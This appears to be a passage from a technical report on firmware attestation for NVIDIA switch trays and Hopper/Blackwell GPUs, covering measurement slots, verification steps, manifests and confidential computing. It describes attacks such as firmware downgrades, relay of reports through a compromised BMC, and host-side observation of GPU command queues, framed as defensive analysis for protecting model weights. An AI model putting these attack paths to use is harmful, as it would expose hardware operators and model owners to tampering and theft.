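The list stops at the start of the operating system and has no entry for the programs that NVOS runs afterwards. A good report from all six parts therefore does not show what an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, has since done on the switch.

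### The 64 measurement slots

Each ERoT returns 64 numbered measurements of itself and the component it protects. Each component has two flash chips for its firmware, and the ERoT keeps two copies of its own firmware internally. NVIDIA calls the copy that booted "active" and the other "inactive".

NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* describes the measurement slots for ERoT firmware version 01.04.0009.0000 or later. NVIDIA publishes reference values for 28 of them. Another 12 hold information that has no reference value, and the remaining 24 are reserved, unused or obsolete.

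| Content | Slots | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Report format, type of component, identifier for finding the right reference values | 1, 2, 64 | Yes |
| ERoT's own firmware: the running code, both stored copies and their headers | 4–6, 27–28 | Yes |
| Component's firmware: both stored copies and their metadata | 9–10, 31–32 | Yes |
| Component's firmware that actually booted, and its metadata | 62–63 | Yes |
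| ERoT's one-time settings and a configuration value | 13, 45 | Yes |
| Anti-rollback and key revocation fuses, security version numbers, revocation mode | 14–20 | Yes |
| Hashes of the firmware keys for the ERoT and the component | 46–49 | Yes |
| Debug token status | 51 | Yes |
| Debug token configuration | 50 | No |
| ERoT serial number, tray enumeration ID | 26, 44 | No |
| Which copy booted, boot status | 35, 43 | No |
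| Firmware version numbers and build dates | 36–42 | No |
| Reserved, unused or obsolete | 3, 7–8, 11–12, 21–25, 29–30, 33–34, 52–61 | No |

Slot 4 holds the hash of the code the ERoT is currently running. On the DGX H100, an ERoT keeps running its old firmware after an update until somebody cuts the standby power. If the ERoTs on a switch tray behave the same way, slot 4 would still show the old hash after an update, and the operator could use it to find every tray that needs a full power cycle.

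Slots 9 and 10 hold hashes of the two stored copies of the component's firmware, and slot 62 holds the hash of the firmware that booted. NVIDIA labels the hashes in slots 9 and 10 "cached", which probably means the ERoT computed them earlier and returns the stored result. If so, a change to the flash would appear in the report only after the ERoT hashed the flash again, perhaps at the next restart.

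The fuse slots cover a board's protection against old firmware. If two trays run identical firmware but only one has had its minimum version raised, the other will still accept a downgrade, and the hash of the anti-rollback fuses should differ between them. The hash shows whether the fuses are in the state that NVIDIA's reference assumes, but not the minimum version itself. Similarly, if somebody changed the set of keys that an ERoT trusts, the key hashes in slots 46 to 49 should no longer match the reference.

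Slots 50 and 51 concern debug tokens. NVIDIA does not explain what a token unlocks, but manufacturers commonly use signed files of this kind to switch on test functions in a single chip. Slot 50 fits that use because its fields include a device serial number, a nonce and an ERoT firmware version, which would tie a token to one chip and one request. Slot 51 has flags for whether a token is installed now and whether one has been installed, plus a count of installations.

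NVIDIA publishes a reference value for slot 51, presumably all zeros. If the count also survives a restart, a chip that once held a token would fail the comparison long after the token was removed. The comparison would then flag any chip that someone had unlocked for debugging between the factory and the data centre, including one that NVIDIA's own engineers had unlocked for a repair.

NVIDIA uses one set of reference values for every tray, so the set leaves out anything specific to one device, such as the serial number. Version numbers don't need reference values because a matching hash already identifies the firmware. The missing value for boot status is harder to explain, since an operator would want to know that a component had trouble starting. NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore slots without a reference value, but an operator can still read the boot status slot and set its own rule for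 it.

The slot numbering can change when NVIDIA updates the ERoT firmware, so a script that always looks for the firmware hash in slot 9 may break. NVIDIA therefore tells verifiers to take the structure from each release's reference values.

### One verification over Redfish

The BMC collects the reports from the five ERoTs and passes them on through Redfish on a dedicated network port. To check the first NVSwitch, an operator would proceed as follows.

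1. Log in to the BMC's Redfish server and request the list called ComponentIntegrity. It has five entries, one for each ERoT, and the entry for the first switch is MGX_ERoT_NVSwitch_0.
2. Request that entry. The reply gives the component that the ERoT protects, the location of its certificate chain and the address for requesting measurements.
3. Download the certificate chain. SPDM devices can keep several chains in numbered certificate slots, which are separate from the measurement slots, and NVIDIA's chain is in certificate slot 0.
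4. Generate a random 256-bit nonce. Send it to the BMC with certificate slot 0 and the value 0xFF, which requests all measurements.
5. The BMC starts a task and returns its number. Ask for the task's status until it has finished.
6. Fetch the result, which contains the signed measurements as encoded text and the names of the hash and signature algorithms.
7. Check each certificate up to NVIDIA's root certificate, obtained separately from NVIDIA. Then use the public key in the last certificate to check the signature, and confirm that the signed data includes the nonce from step 4.
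8. Obtain NVIDIA's reference values for the installed release and compare them slot by slot.

If K is the ERoT's public key, s its signature, N the nonce, M = (m₁, …, m₆₄) the measurements, rᵢ the reference value for slot i and R the set of 28 slots that have one, the report passes (again omitting the other signed messages) when

Verify(K, s, N ‖ M) = true, and mᵢ = rᵢ for every i in R.

The verifier communicates only with the BMC, and NVIDIA notes that the exchange between the BMC and the ERoTs is not visible from outside. A compromised BMC cannot forge an ERoT's signature, because the private key never leaves the ERoT, but it can withhold a report or choose where the report comes from.

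Operators can also request the measurements through NVUE, the command and programming interface of NVOS. This route may also depend on the BMC, since NVIDIA's *SPDM Commands*, from the NVOS manual, describes the ERoTs it lists as "in the BMC". The nonce is optional here, and the BMC generates one if the operator leaves it out. An operator should always supply its own, because otherwise a compromised BMC could replay an old report.

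### Reference manifests

NVIDIA publishes the reference values in a Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), a file format from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A CoRIM contains one or more CoMIDs, each holding the expected values for one type of device. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* explains how the CoMIDs map to a switch tray.

The tray has three firmware packages, each with its own set of reference values. The BMC package always includes an FPGA image, so its manifest covers both the BMC and the FPGA. If an operator updates the BMC but not the FPGA, the FPGA may no longer match the new manifest, unless the old and new packages contain the same FPGA firmware. The two NVSwitches share one CoMID because NVIDIA expects them to run the same firmware, except briefly during an update.

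To read a manifest, the operator removes the first six bytes of the file, extracts the CoMIDs with the open-source tool cocli and converts them to readable text. The six bytes appear to hold two outer tags that a later draft of the format dropped. NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* says that the company's networking manifests follow draft 06. NVIDIA's *Tools and Utilities* says that cocli needed a special compatibility build as of July 2025.

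These steps extract the values without checking who signed them. NVIDIA's *COSE Validation* covers the signature check. Each manifest contains a web link to the signer's certificate and a hash of that certificate. The certificate belongs to a three-level chain that NVIDIA uses only for manifests. The operator should follow that chain to a root certificate it already holds, because a forged manifest could link to a forged certificate with a matching hash.

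The IETF wiki page *nvidia endorsement distribution api* examines a manifest for NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network adapter and criticises this arrangement. It suggests that the link is less useful so deep in the file and that NVIDIA could include the whole certificate chain with the signature. It also finds that the reference values have no product identifier, so software cannot sort them by product. For the ERoTs, slot 64 gives the verifier an identifier for finding the right CoMID.

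NVIDIA runs a public service for downloading manifests, but the CoRIMs listed there cover only network adapters and BlueField cards. Operators probably have to get the switch tray's manifests with the firmware releases.

### A false mismatch after an update

The reference values apply only when both copies of a component's firmware are identical. The copies differ for a few minutes after each update, while the ERoT overwrites the old image with the new one. For example, an operator might update an NVSwitch from release A to release B, whose images have the hashes H(A) and H(B).

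| Slot | Just after the restart | After the background copy | Reference for release B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, active copy | H(B) | H(B) | H(B) |
| 10, inactive copy | H(A) | H(B) | H(B) |
| 62, firmware that booted | H(B) | H(B) | H(B) |

A report from the first few minutes fails at slot 10, although nothing is wrong. The slots for the inactive copy's metadata and security version may fail too. The remedy is to request a new report after the copying finishes.

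Making the verifier skip the inactive copy would remove the false alarms, but it would also hide an old release in the backup flash, which the component might start from after a fault. A better rule would be to accept a mismatch in the inactive copy only if that copy matches the previous release, and only for a limited time. NVIDIA does not propose such a rule.

### Three attacks on the report

NVIDIA has not published tests of these reports against attackers, so the outcomes below are inferences from its description of the slots and from how the ERoT handles firmware at power-on.

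In the simplest attack, an intruder changes the NVSwitch firmware in one of the two flash chips. At the next restart, the ERoT should find the signature invalid and use the other copy. The switch then runs clean firmware, but the hash of the altered copy no longer matches its reference, so the operator learns of the tampering. If the intruder altered both copies, the switch would presumably not start, but the ERoT could still report. As on the HGX boards, the check would not detect an exploit of the running firmware and could miss extra hardware on the flash bus.

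An intruder could also install an old NVSwitch release with a known vulnerability. The ERoT should refuse it if NVIDIA has raised the minimum version in the fuses. Otherwise, the switch starts normally and the ERoT signs an accurate report of the old firmware, which fails verification against the manifest for the current release.

Old firmware may well pass a check against the manifest for its own release, because that manifest also has a valid NVIDIA signature. In the ConnectX-7 example on the IETF wiki, the signer's certificate is valid until the end of 2039. A verifier that reads the installed version from slot 36 and looks up the matching manifest could therefore accept almost any release that NVIDIA has published. To catch a downgrade, the operator needs its own list of acceptable releases and has to remove a release when NVIDIA announces a flaw in it.

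The relay attack is the most troublesome. Suppose an intruder controls the BMC of tray X and can also reach a healthy tray Y. When the operator sends a nonce to tray X, the intruder forwards it to tray Y and returns tray Y's answer. The certificate chain ends at NVIDIA, the nonce is fresh and all 28 measurements match. The comparison with reference values does not tie the report to tray X. The ERoT's serial number in slot 26 would reveal the substitution, but a verifier that follows NVIDIA's instructions ignores that slot.

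The same attack could work within a single tray. The two NVSwitches share one set of reference values, so a compromised BMC could return one switch's report when asked for the other's.

The operator can close this gap by recording each ERoT's identity at delivery. If K_X is the public key recorded for a given position in tray X, the operator adds one condition:

K = K_X.

The recorded key has to stay the same across firmware updates. NVIDIA says the ERoT's chain complies with DICE, a standard under which some of a device's keys can depend on the firmware it runs, so the last key in the chain may change with an update. In that case, the operator would record the device's identity key, which is higher in the chain, and check that the chain leads from it to the key that signed the report.

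### The TPM's measurements

The TPM on the host CPU covers the stage after the firmware has started. It stores measurements in numbered registers called PCRs (platform configuration registers). On request, it signs a selection of them together with a nonce, and the signed result is called a quote. The BMC cannot supply these quotes. The operator requests them through NVOS, over separate network ports connected to the host CPU, so a full check of one tray requires access to both the BMC and NVOS.

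NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (December 2025 edition) gives reference values only for PCR 0, which covers the core UEFI firmware, and PCR 7, which covers the host's Secure Boot policy. It gives none for PCR 4, which holds the measurements of the boot loaders and the kernel. The TPM signs a hash of the software that starts NVOS, but the operator has no value from NVIDIA to compare it with.

If PCR 7 matches its reference value, Secure Boot has the expected settings and certificates, and the host should have refused a kernel without a valid signature. But an old kernel that NVIDIA had signed would still start, and PCR 0 and PCR 7 might not change. An operator could probably create its own reference for PCR 4 by installing a release on a tray it trusts and recording the value, then compare the other trays with it.

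The register values also depend on the software that records them. According to NVIDIA's *TPM*, the NVOS manual for InfiniBand switches, UEFI measures itself into PCR 0 and then measures Shim, the first boot loader. Shim measures GRUB, the second boot loader, and GRUB measures the kernel. If the GB200 tray works the same way, malicious UEFI firmware could record the hash of a clean image in PCR 0. The ERoT beside the CPU hashes the UEFI image independently, so an operator who trusted only the TPM would lose that second check.

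### Identity keys and independent verification

Every attestation chain on the switch tray ends at an NVIDIA certificate authority, and NVIDIA supports no alternative for the ERoTs. For the TPM, NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes a chain with four levels:

NVIDIA's root → TPM authority at NVIDIA's headquarters → authority for a manufacturing facility → the TPM's attestation key.

The facility's authority certifies each tray directly during production. Anyone who stole a facility's signing key could create certificates for fake TPMs, and those certificates would pass until NVIDIA revoked that authority and operators checked for the revocation. The TPM also has an endorsement key certified by its manufacturer, the only key on the tray that NVIDIA documents with a certificate from another company. The endorsement key can decrypt but not sign, so it cannot sign quotes in place of the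 attestation key.

An owner that runs its own verifier can decide which releases to accept, record the devices it has bought and keep its own logs, without asking NVIDIA to evaluate each report. The owner still has to trust NVIDIA, because the verifier would accept a malicious image if NVIDIA signed it and published its hash.

A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Broadcom, describes a way to reduce this dependence. When a device arrives, the data-centre operator checks it once against the manufacturer's certificate, then issues its own certificate for the device's key. Later checks rely on the operator's root. If somebody later compromises the manufacturer's certificate authority, the operator can still trust reports from devices it has already registered. An operator also needs only one root key for hardware from several vendors.

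The ERoTs do not let customers install their own certificate chains. The draft uses certificate commands from SPDM 1.3, whereas the ERoTs on the tray use SPDM 1.1. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* says that customers can install their own chains in that network adapter's free certificate slots. NVIDIA does not explain why the ERoTs lack this option.

An owner can get some of the same benefit without storing anything on the chip by keeping a signed register of the ERoT keys it accepted at delivery, as it would to stop a relay attack, and rejecting any others. Someone who later stole NVIDIA's certificate signing keys could create fake devices, but could not impersonate a registered one without extracting that chip's private key. The register would not help if the theft came before delivery, and the owner would have to update it after every repair.

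A customer who rents capacity in the rack would probably have to accept the cloud provider's copy of the reports, because both routes to the measurements require a login to the tray's management systems, which the provider is unlikely to give a tenant. The tenant could check NVIDIA's signatures on the reports and ask the provider to include a nonce of the tenant's choosing, but it would have no register of keys to show that the reports came from the switches carrying its traffic.

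NVIDIA's newer switch hardware changes where some of the measurements come from. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* shows the next switch chip reporting hashes of its own firmware, which a security processor inside the chip can supply. The certificates still chain to an NVIDIA root. *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists a platform identity root for the company's devices and, below it, separate certificate authorities for the Vera Rubin generation's switch trays.

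## The root of trust inside NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have an on-chip root of trust, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which checks the GPU's firmware whether or not there is also an ERoT beside the GPU. The GPU can then sign a report of the firmware it loaded.

NVIDIA has published little about how these parts work together, and much of the firmware is closed. The most detailed outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), an MLSys 2026 paper from IBM Research and Ohio State University. The researchers reconstructed the design by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100 GPU and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

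### From boot ROM to control processor

The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power and runs independently of the host CPU. It first runs code from its own unchangeable boot ROM. By the time the operating system loads a GPU driver, the FSP has finished its secure boot and is ready for commands.

It then starts the GPU System Processor (GSP), which handles initialisation and resource management for the rest of the chip. The GSP's main firmware is GSP-RM (RM stands for "resource manager"). The VBIOS is stored in flash on the board, but NVIDIA typically ships GSP-RM in the driver package, so GSP-RM is stored on the server's disk and can change with every driver update. An operator who compares only the firmware versions on the board could miss such a change.

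A smaller program, the FMC, runs between the FSP and GSP-RM. Gu and colleagues expand the name as "First Mutable Code", a common term for the first program in a boot chain that the manufacturer can still change. The Linux kernel documentation expands it as "Falcon Microcontroller", after an older family of NVIDIA controllers. Gu and colleagues reconstruct the start-up sequence on Hopper as follows.

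1. The driver unpacks the FMC and GSP-RM and places both in ordinary system memory. It also works out how much protected memory the GSP will need.
2. The driver sends the FSP a chain-of-trust message, which gives the location of the FMC and the data needed to authenticate it.
3. The FSP copies the FMC, checks its signature and starts it.
4. The FMC reserves memory on the GPU, copies GSP-RM into it and checks that copy.
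5. The FMC points the GSP at the first instruction of the verified firmware. If confidential computing is on, the GSP and the driver then set up encrypted channels.

Host software can write to ordinary system memory, so an intruder on the host could alter the images there at any time. This should not help the intruder, because the FSP and the FMC each copy the code before checking it. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the hardware also prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset.

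Ampere, the generation before Hopper, needed more boot stages and more work from the driver. Its chain began in the boot ROM of SEC2, another security processor on the chip. That ROM verified the Booter, a program that ran on SEC2 and loaded GSP-RM onto the GSP. Zhi Wang, who wrote the kernel documentation on the FSP, told its reviewer, Courbot (2026), that he had left out a stage, FWSEC-FRTS, which runs on the GSP before the Booter starts. According to Hubbard, a developer of the same open-source driver, Turing and Ada also load the Booter through SEC2.

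| | Ampere | Hopper and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chain starts | Boot ROM of SEC2 | Boot ROM of the FSP |
| Code that loads GSP-RM | Booter | FMC |
| Extra stages that the driver manages | FWSEC-FRTS and device initialisation | None |
| Driver's part | Extracts microcode from the VBIOS and coordinates two processors | Waits for the FSP, then sends one message |

The newer design gives the driver fewer chances to make a mistake and gives an intruder who controls the driver fewer steps to interfere with. The GPU checks signatures on the chip in both designs, so the newer one is mainly simpler. The change does not by itself show that anyone could have broken the Ampere sequence.

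### The chain-of-trust message and its public key

The driver sends the chain-of-trust message through a queue it shares with the FSP. The header contains NVIDIA's PCI vendor ID and a code for the message type, and the payload has six main items.

| Item | Use |
|---|---|
| Address of the FMC in system memory | Lets the FSP find the image |
| SHA-384 hash of the FMC | Fixes the expected content |
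| Public key | Checks the signature |
| Signature | Shows that the holder of the private key approved the FMC |
| Position and size of a region in GPU memory for Firmware Runtime Services | Reserves space for later firmware |
| Address of the GSP's boot settings | Tells the GSP how to start |

The kernel documentation describes the key and signature as RSA-3K, meaning RSA with 3,072-bit numbers. That fits Hopper but not every Blackwell chip. In June 2026, Courbot (2026) pointed out on the kernel mailing list that RSA-3K keys and signatures are 384 bytes long by convention, and that a shorter one did not sound possible. The next day Tabi (2026), an NVIDIA engineer, posted the actual lengths. Both are 384 bytes on the Hopper chip GH100 and the Blackwell chip GB10B, but on the Blackwell chips GB100 and GB202 the key is 97 bytes and the signature 96. The hash is 48 bytes on all four chips, the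 length of a SHA-384 hash.

The shorter lengths match a 384-bit elliptic curve. A public key on such a curve is a point with two 48-byte coordinates, and the usual uncompressed format adds one byte in front:

1 + 48 + 48 = 97.

A signature consists of two 48-byte numbers, or 96 bytes, so NVIDIA has probably moved these Blackwell chips from RSA to elliptic-curve signatures, though Tabi does not name the algorithm in the message. The message format also changed, since Hopper uses version 1 of the exchange and Blackwell uses version 2 (Hubbard, 2026).

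It is odd at first sight that the driver supplies the public key. Suppose the FSP checked only that the signature matched the key in the message. An intruder who controlled the driver could write a malicious firmware image X, generate a new key pair with private key k′ and public key K′, and send X with its hash, K′ and the signature

σ′ = Sign(k′, H(X)).

The check Verify(K′, σ′, H(X)) would succeed, but the signature would not prove that X is authentic. Secure boot works only if the FSP also compares the key with a value the driver cannot change, such as a hash in the chip's fuses.

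It is unclear how the FSP makes that comparison. The kernel documentation describes only checking the signature against the supplied key and hash. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA signs the images but do not identify where the GPU stores its reference for the key. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that a GPU runs only NVIDIA-signed firmware, which implies that such a reference exists.

Other products offer a likely model for how a data-centre GPU stores its trusted key hash. According to NVIDIA's *Fuse Configuration File*, a guide for its Jetson Thor robotics modules, the manufacturer of the finished product burns a hash of up to 16 public keys into the chip's fuses. NVIDIA's BlueField cards also keep a key hash in fuses. In Caliptra, a CHIPS Alliance project, the boot ROM hashes the public keys that arrive with the firmware and stops the boot if the result differs from a fused value, according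 to the project's source code documentation. A data-centre GPU could do the same, but NVIDIA could also put the trusted hash in the FSP's own firmware, which the boot ROM has already verified.

The location of the hash would matter if someone stole the private key that signs the FMC. NVIDIA could replace the trusted key with an update if the hash is in firmware, but would need spare keys or a revocation fuse planned in advance if it is in fuses. An outside tester could check whether the FSP rejects an unknown key by signing a harmless altered FMC with one and sending it to a GPU, but a rejection would not show where the hash is stored.

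The FSP also accepts requests to read and change the GPU's settings ("knobs" in the kernel documentation), one of which turns on confidential computing. Each knob has an active value for the current boot and a persistent value that takes effect at the next boot, so switching off confidential computing on a running GPU has no effect until a reset. Gu and colleagues include an attacker who changes the GPU's configuration, through host software or the BMC, among the threats NVIDIA's design must withstand.

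### A fused identity and an attestation key

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret called the Device Identity Key into fuses inside each GPU. The key is unique to the chip and cannot change. When the GPU starts, it combines this fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive an attestation key. If s is the fused secret and m the measurements, the attestation key is

AK = f(s, m),

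where f is a one-way function that the GPU computes internally. The GPU uses AK to sign its reports and the Device Identity Key to sign a certificate for AK.

With this scheme, a change in the measured firmware gives the GPU a different attestation key. If a flaw in one firmware version let an intruder copy a GPU's attestation key, installing a fixed version would change m, and the GPU would derive a new key that differs from the stolen one. The old certificate would still carry a valid signature from the Device Identity Key, however, so a verifier would have to refuse certificates from the flawed version. As with the switch trays, an operator's register of GPUs should hold the identity key.

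Gu and colleagues describe a chain of five certificates:

NVIDIA's root → GPU model → provisioner → device identity → attestation.

The provisioner is the NVIDIA certificate authority that certifies individual chips. The GPU supplies the last two certificates, and NVIDIA's driver supplies the other three.

NVIDIA holds every key above the device identity. If a thief stole one GPU's fused key, NVIDIA could revoke that GPU's certificate. If a thief stole the provisioner's signing key, they could certify fake GPUs. Revoking the provisioner's certificate would invalidate the fake GPUs' certificates, but also those of every genuine GPU under it until NVIDIA issued new ones. Gu and colleagues do not establish whether the chip generates the fused secret itself or the factory injects it, which is riskier.

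### Checking a GPU's report

NVIDIA designed GPU attestation for confidential computing, where the verifier runs inside a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts this machine's memory so that the server's owner cannot read it. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs need such a machine, based on AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, to protect a workload. Gu and colleagues describe the attestation check in detail.

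1. The verifier collects the certificates from the GPU and the driver. It discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false root with a matching false chain.
2. It checks the signatures up to the root. For each certificate it also asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether NVIDIA has withdrawn the certificate. The service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard way to look up one certificate at a time.
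3. It requests the attestation report from the GPU and checks the signature with the key in the attestation certificate.
4. It reads two identifiers in the report, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, and downloads the matching reference manifests from another NVIDIA service. A manifest of this kind is called a RIM (Reference Integrity Manifest).
5. It checks each manifest's format and signature. The manifests have their own certificate chain, and the verifier again supplies the root itself.
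6. It compares the measurements in the report with the values that the manifests allow. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration.

If any measurement differs from the allowed values, the check fails. If everything passes, the user can set the GPU to "ready". According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, CUDA programs can run only after this step. CUDA is NVIDIA's software platform for computing on GPUs, and almost all training on NVIDIA hardware uses it.

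As on the switch trays, a GPU with old firmware may well pass attestation, because the verifier chooses the manifest that matches the version in the GPU's report. However, NVIDIA lists software rollback among the attacks that its confidential mode should resist.

A successful check depends on several parties, some of which only have to be honest or competent in advance, while others have to respond during the check.

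| Party | Has to answer during the check? | Why the verifier relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU | Yes | Keeps its keys secret and measures firmware correctly |
| NVIDIA's driver | Yes | Relays certificates and the report, but cannot forge them |
| NVIDIA's certificate authorities | No | Certified only genuine GPUs and genuine manifests |
| NVIDIA's revocation service | Yes, unless a recent answer is still valid | Knows which certificates NVIDIA has withdrawn |
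| NVIDIA's manifest service | Only if the verifier has no saved manifest | Supplies the reference values |
| The CPU and its maker | Yes, for the CPU's own attestation | Protects the virtual machine in which the verifier runs |

The entries on saved answers are inferences from how signed files and OCSP generally work. A signed manifest is as trustworthy from a local disk as from NVIDIA's server, but a saved answer about revocation goes out of date because its purpose is to report recent changes.

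The need for a connection to NVIDIA is a problem for training clusters isolated from the internet. A cluster's owner could let one server forward the requests, but that server would then connect the cluster to the outside world. If the verifier cannot reach the revocation service, it must either reject the GPU or risk accepting a revoked certificate. Accepting the GPU whenever the service does not respond gives little protection, since the owner of a rented server could block the requests.

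NVIDIA could also see which GPU a customer is checking and when, because a request to the revocation service has to identify a certificate, and one of the five certificates belongs to a single GPU.

### Which processor signs the report

Accounts of the GPU's security processors differ, even among NVIDIA sources. Gu and colleagues compared NVIDIA's 2023 conference talk and its patents with the driver's behaviour. The kernel documentation and an NVIDIA engineer's forum answer give two more versions.

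| Task | Processor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start the GSP on Hopper | FSP | All that cover it |
| Start the GSP on Blackwell | FSP | Linux kernel documentation |
| | FSP, or SEC2 as an alternative | Gu and colleagues, from NVIDIA's driver code |
| Start SEC2 | GSP | NVIDIA forum answer |
| Switch on confidential mode | FSP | NVIDIA's 2023 talk |
| | SEC2 | NVIDIA's patents |
| Produce the attestation | FSP | NVIDIA's 2023 talk |
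| | SEC2 | NVIDIA's patents |
| | A separate partition on the GSP | NVIDIA forum answer |

The sources disagree less than they seem to. According to the kernel documentation, SEC2 plays no part in starting Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, but that account ends once GSP-RM is running. This is compatible with the forum answer, in which SEC2 starts after the GSP.

Gu and colleagues conclude from the driver code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell and later GPUs, in much the same way as the FSP does. But the kernel documentation describes only one route, through the FSP, for both Hopper and Blackwell. The two accounts may describe different Blackwell chips, or NVIDIA's own driver may support a route that the open-source driver does not use.

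The three accounts name three different processors as the signer. The paper is not wholly consistent on this point. It states that only SEC2 can read the Device Identity Key, but also that the device identity certificate belongs to the GSP's boot ROM. The forum answer is the most specific, because it separates the partition that builds the messages from the one that signs them, but it is brief and concerns Hopper. Patents are weaker evidence about a finished product, since lawyers write them to cover many possible designs.

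Gu and colleagues argue that the choice makes no difference to security, because the FSP and SEC2 are both inside the GPU's trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer who accepts or rejects the whole GPU, but less convincing for someone who wants to know how far one bug could spread. The GSP runs a large resource manager that processes requests from the driver. If the signing code also runs on the GSP, a bug that let an intruder cross from one GSP partition to another might expose the attestation key. If SEC2 does the signing, the same bug would not expose the key, but SEC2 has its own exposure, because ordinary CUDA programs can send it work, whereas they cannot communicate with the GSP directly.

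### What the host can still see

With confidential computing off, secure boot does little to keep model weights from the server's administrators. Even if the GPU runs only genuine NVIDIA firmware, they can still read and change its control registers and memory over PCIe, through windows called base address registers (BARs) that make parts of the GPU appear as memory addresses on the host. With confidential computing on, the BAR0 Decoupler hides most of the control registers, and the GPU blocks host access to a protected region that covers most of its memory.

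Gu and colleagues tested how much remains visible. Their server had two AMD EPYC 9634 processors with SEV-SNP enabled and eight H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. They passed one GPU to a confidential virtual machine, because confidential computing on that server did not yet support several GPUs. They used two guest systems, with NVIDIA driver versions 550.54.15 and 570.86.15. They wrote a scanning program that acted as an intruder on the host and read the whole 16 MB control register window four bytes at a time, for a total of 4,194,304 reads in each mode.

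| Result of the read | Confidential computing off | Confidential computing on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

(The figure for zeros with confidential computing off is the remainder after the other two results.)

The decoupler cut the number of fields that return a value from about 333,000 to 1,042. The remaining fields are a concern mainly because nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of them do. NVIDIA has no public specification for the registers, and only a few appear in its open-source code. The team wants NVIDIA to explain what the remaining registers do and why the host needs them.

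One exposed register is known to hold a pointer that moves whenever the GPU records a memory fault, for example after a program reads an invalid address. The host can therefore count faults but cannot read the encrypted fault records. Since faults are rare, the researchers consider the risk low. Other registers could pose as little risk, but the scan can't show whether they do.

The true number of readable registers could be higher than 1,042, because a zero could mean that the decoupler blocked the read, that no register exists at that address, or that the register contains zero. The scan also did not try to write to registers, which matters because NVIDIA's 2025 bulletin on the HGX boards included a flaw in which a customer could disable a GPU by writing to a register.

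The researchers also examined the commands that the driver sends to the GSP. Commands and replies pass through separate queues in memory that the host can read. The driver and the GSP encrypt the content of each command but leave the headers and queue pointers in plain text. An intruder on the host can find the queues by scanning memory in 4,096-byte steps for a page whose first entry is its own address. The intruder can then infer the type of a command from a field that gives its number of elements, in some cases with high accuracy. The intruder could also change the pointers to reorder, repeat or leave out commands, although the encryption prevents changes to their content. The team recommends encrypting this metadata too and reported all its findings to NVIDIA.

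A host that only knows which commands the driver sends does not learn the weights. Observing the commands over time might reveal when a job starts or how much memory it uses. Altering their order could disrupt a job or perhaps put the GPU in an unexpected state, but the researchers did not demonstrate any attack beyond that.

Researchers also found smaller weaknesses. Among 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GSP, the 4,096-byte ones took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer could estimate a transfer's size from its duration. SEC2 also cannot encrypt the signals it returns to the driver, so an intruder could tamper with the signal that it has finished wiping GPU memory a program no longer needs.

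The study has the least evidence about the route CUDA uses to move model weights and training data between the CPU and the GPU. NVIDIA keeps the relevant CUDA software closed, but the researchers could see that it obtains encryption keys for the GPU's copy engines, which move large blocks of data. They infer that it encrypts the weights on the way, but rate both the confidentiality and the integrity of this route as unknown. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the GPU encrypts all data that enters or leaves it, using 256-bit AES-GCM, a standard method that also detects changes to the data. Outsiders have not confirmed this for the CUDA route.

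### What the GPU's report leaves out

A GPU's attestation report covers only that GPU, not the NVSwitches, management controllers or network adapters on the same server. A server could pass every GPU check while its baseboard management controller (BMC) ran malicious firmware.

The report also covers only part of the GPU's software. It gives the driver version, but much of the driver runs on the CPU, where the GPU cannot measure it. In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU's attestation has to cover that part. The two checks depend on each other because the virtual machine has full authority to configure the GPU, so an intruder who breaks into it can use the GPU as its owner would. Gu and colleagues cite several published attacks on AMD's and Intel's protection for virtual machines, so a thief could realistically gain access this way.

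The GPU's report also does not cover training code. The GPU signs the report before the CUDA programs start, and the manifests hold reference values for NVIDIA's firmware, not for a customer's programs. If someone at an AI company added a few lines to a training script that sent a copy of the weights to an outside server, the GPU's report would still match the reference values. The encryption between CPU and GPU would not prevent this, since the script runs inside the protected virtual machine and can read the unencrypted weights. To guard against such a change, the company has to review its code, control who can start a job and restrict where the virtual machine can send data.

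A valid report does not rule out physical attacks on the chip. The GPU has to keep weights unencrypted in its memory while it computes with them, and NVIDIA's confidential mode is not designed to stop someone from opening the chip package and reading that memory directly. Gu and colleagues also exclude this attack from their study because they consider it difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A thief with several GPUs who needed to succeed on only one might still accept that risk.

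## Attesting many GPUs as one system

A GPU's attestation report covers only that GPU. Training a large model takes many GPUs, which exchange data through links, switches and CPUs.

### What leaves a GPU during training

Developers divide large models among GPUs in several ways. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs add up their partial results after each layer in an all-reduce. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and trains on different examples. An all-reduce then combines their gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts each weight. This traffic runs over NVLink inside a server or rack and over the network between servers. The weights pass through the CPU when a job starts and normally again whenever the job saves a copy of them.

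Gradients are almost as sensitive as weights. In the simplest training method, if w_t is the weights at step t, g_t the combined gradient and η the step size, then after T steps

w_T = w_0 − η(g_0 + g_1 + … + g_{T−1}).

An eavesdropper who had one early copy of the model and recorded every later gradient could compute the final weights. Real jobs use more complicated update rules, but those also compute the weights from the gradients. The recording would be enormous, so stealing a copy of the finished model is usually easier.

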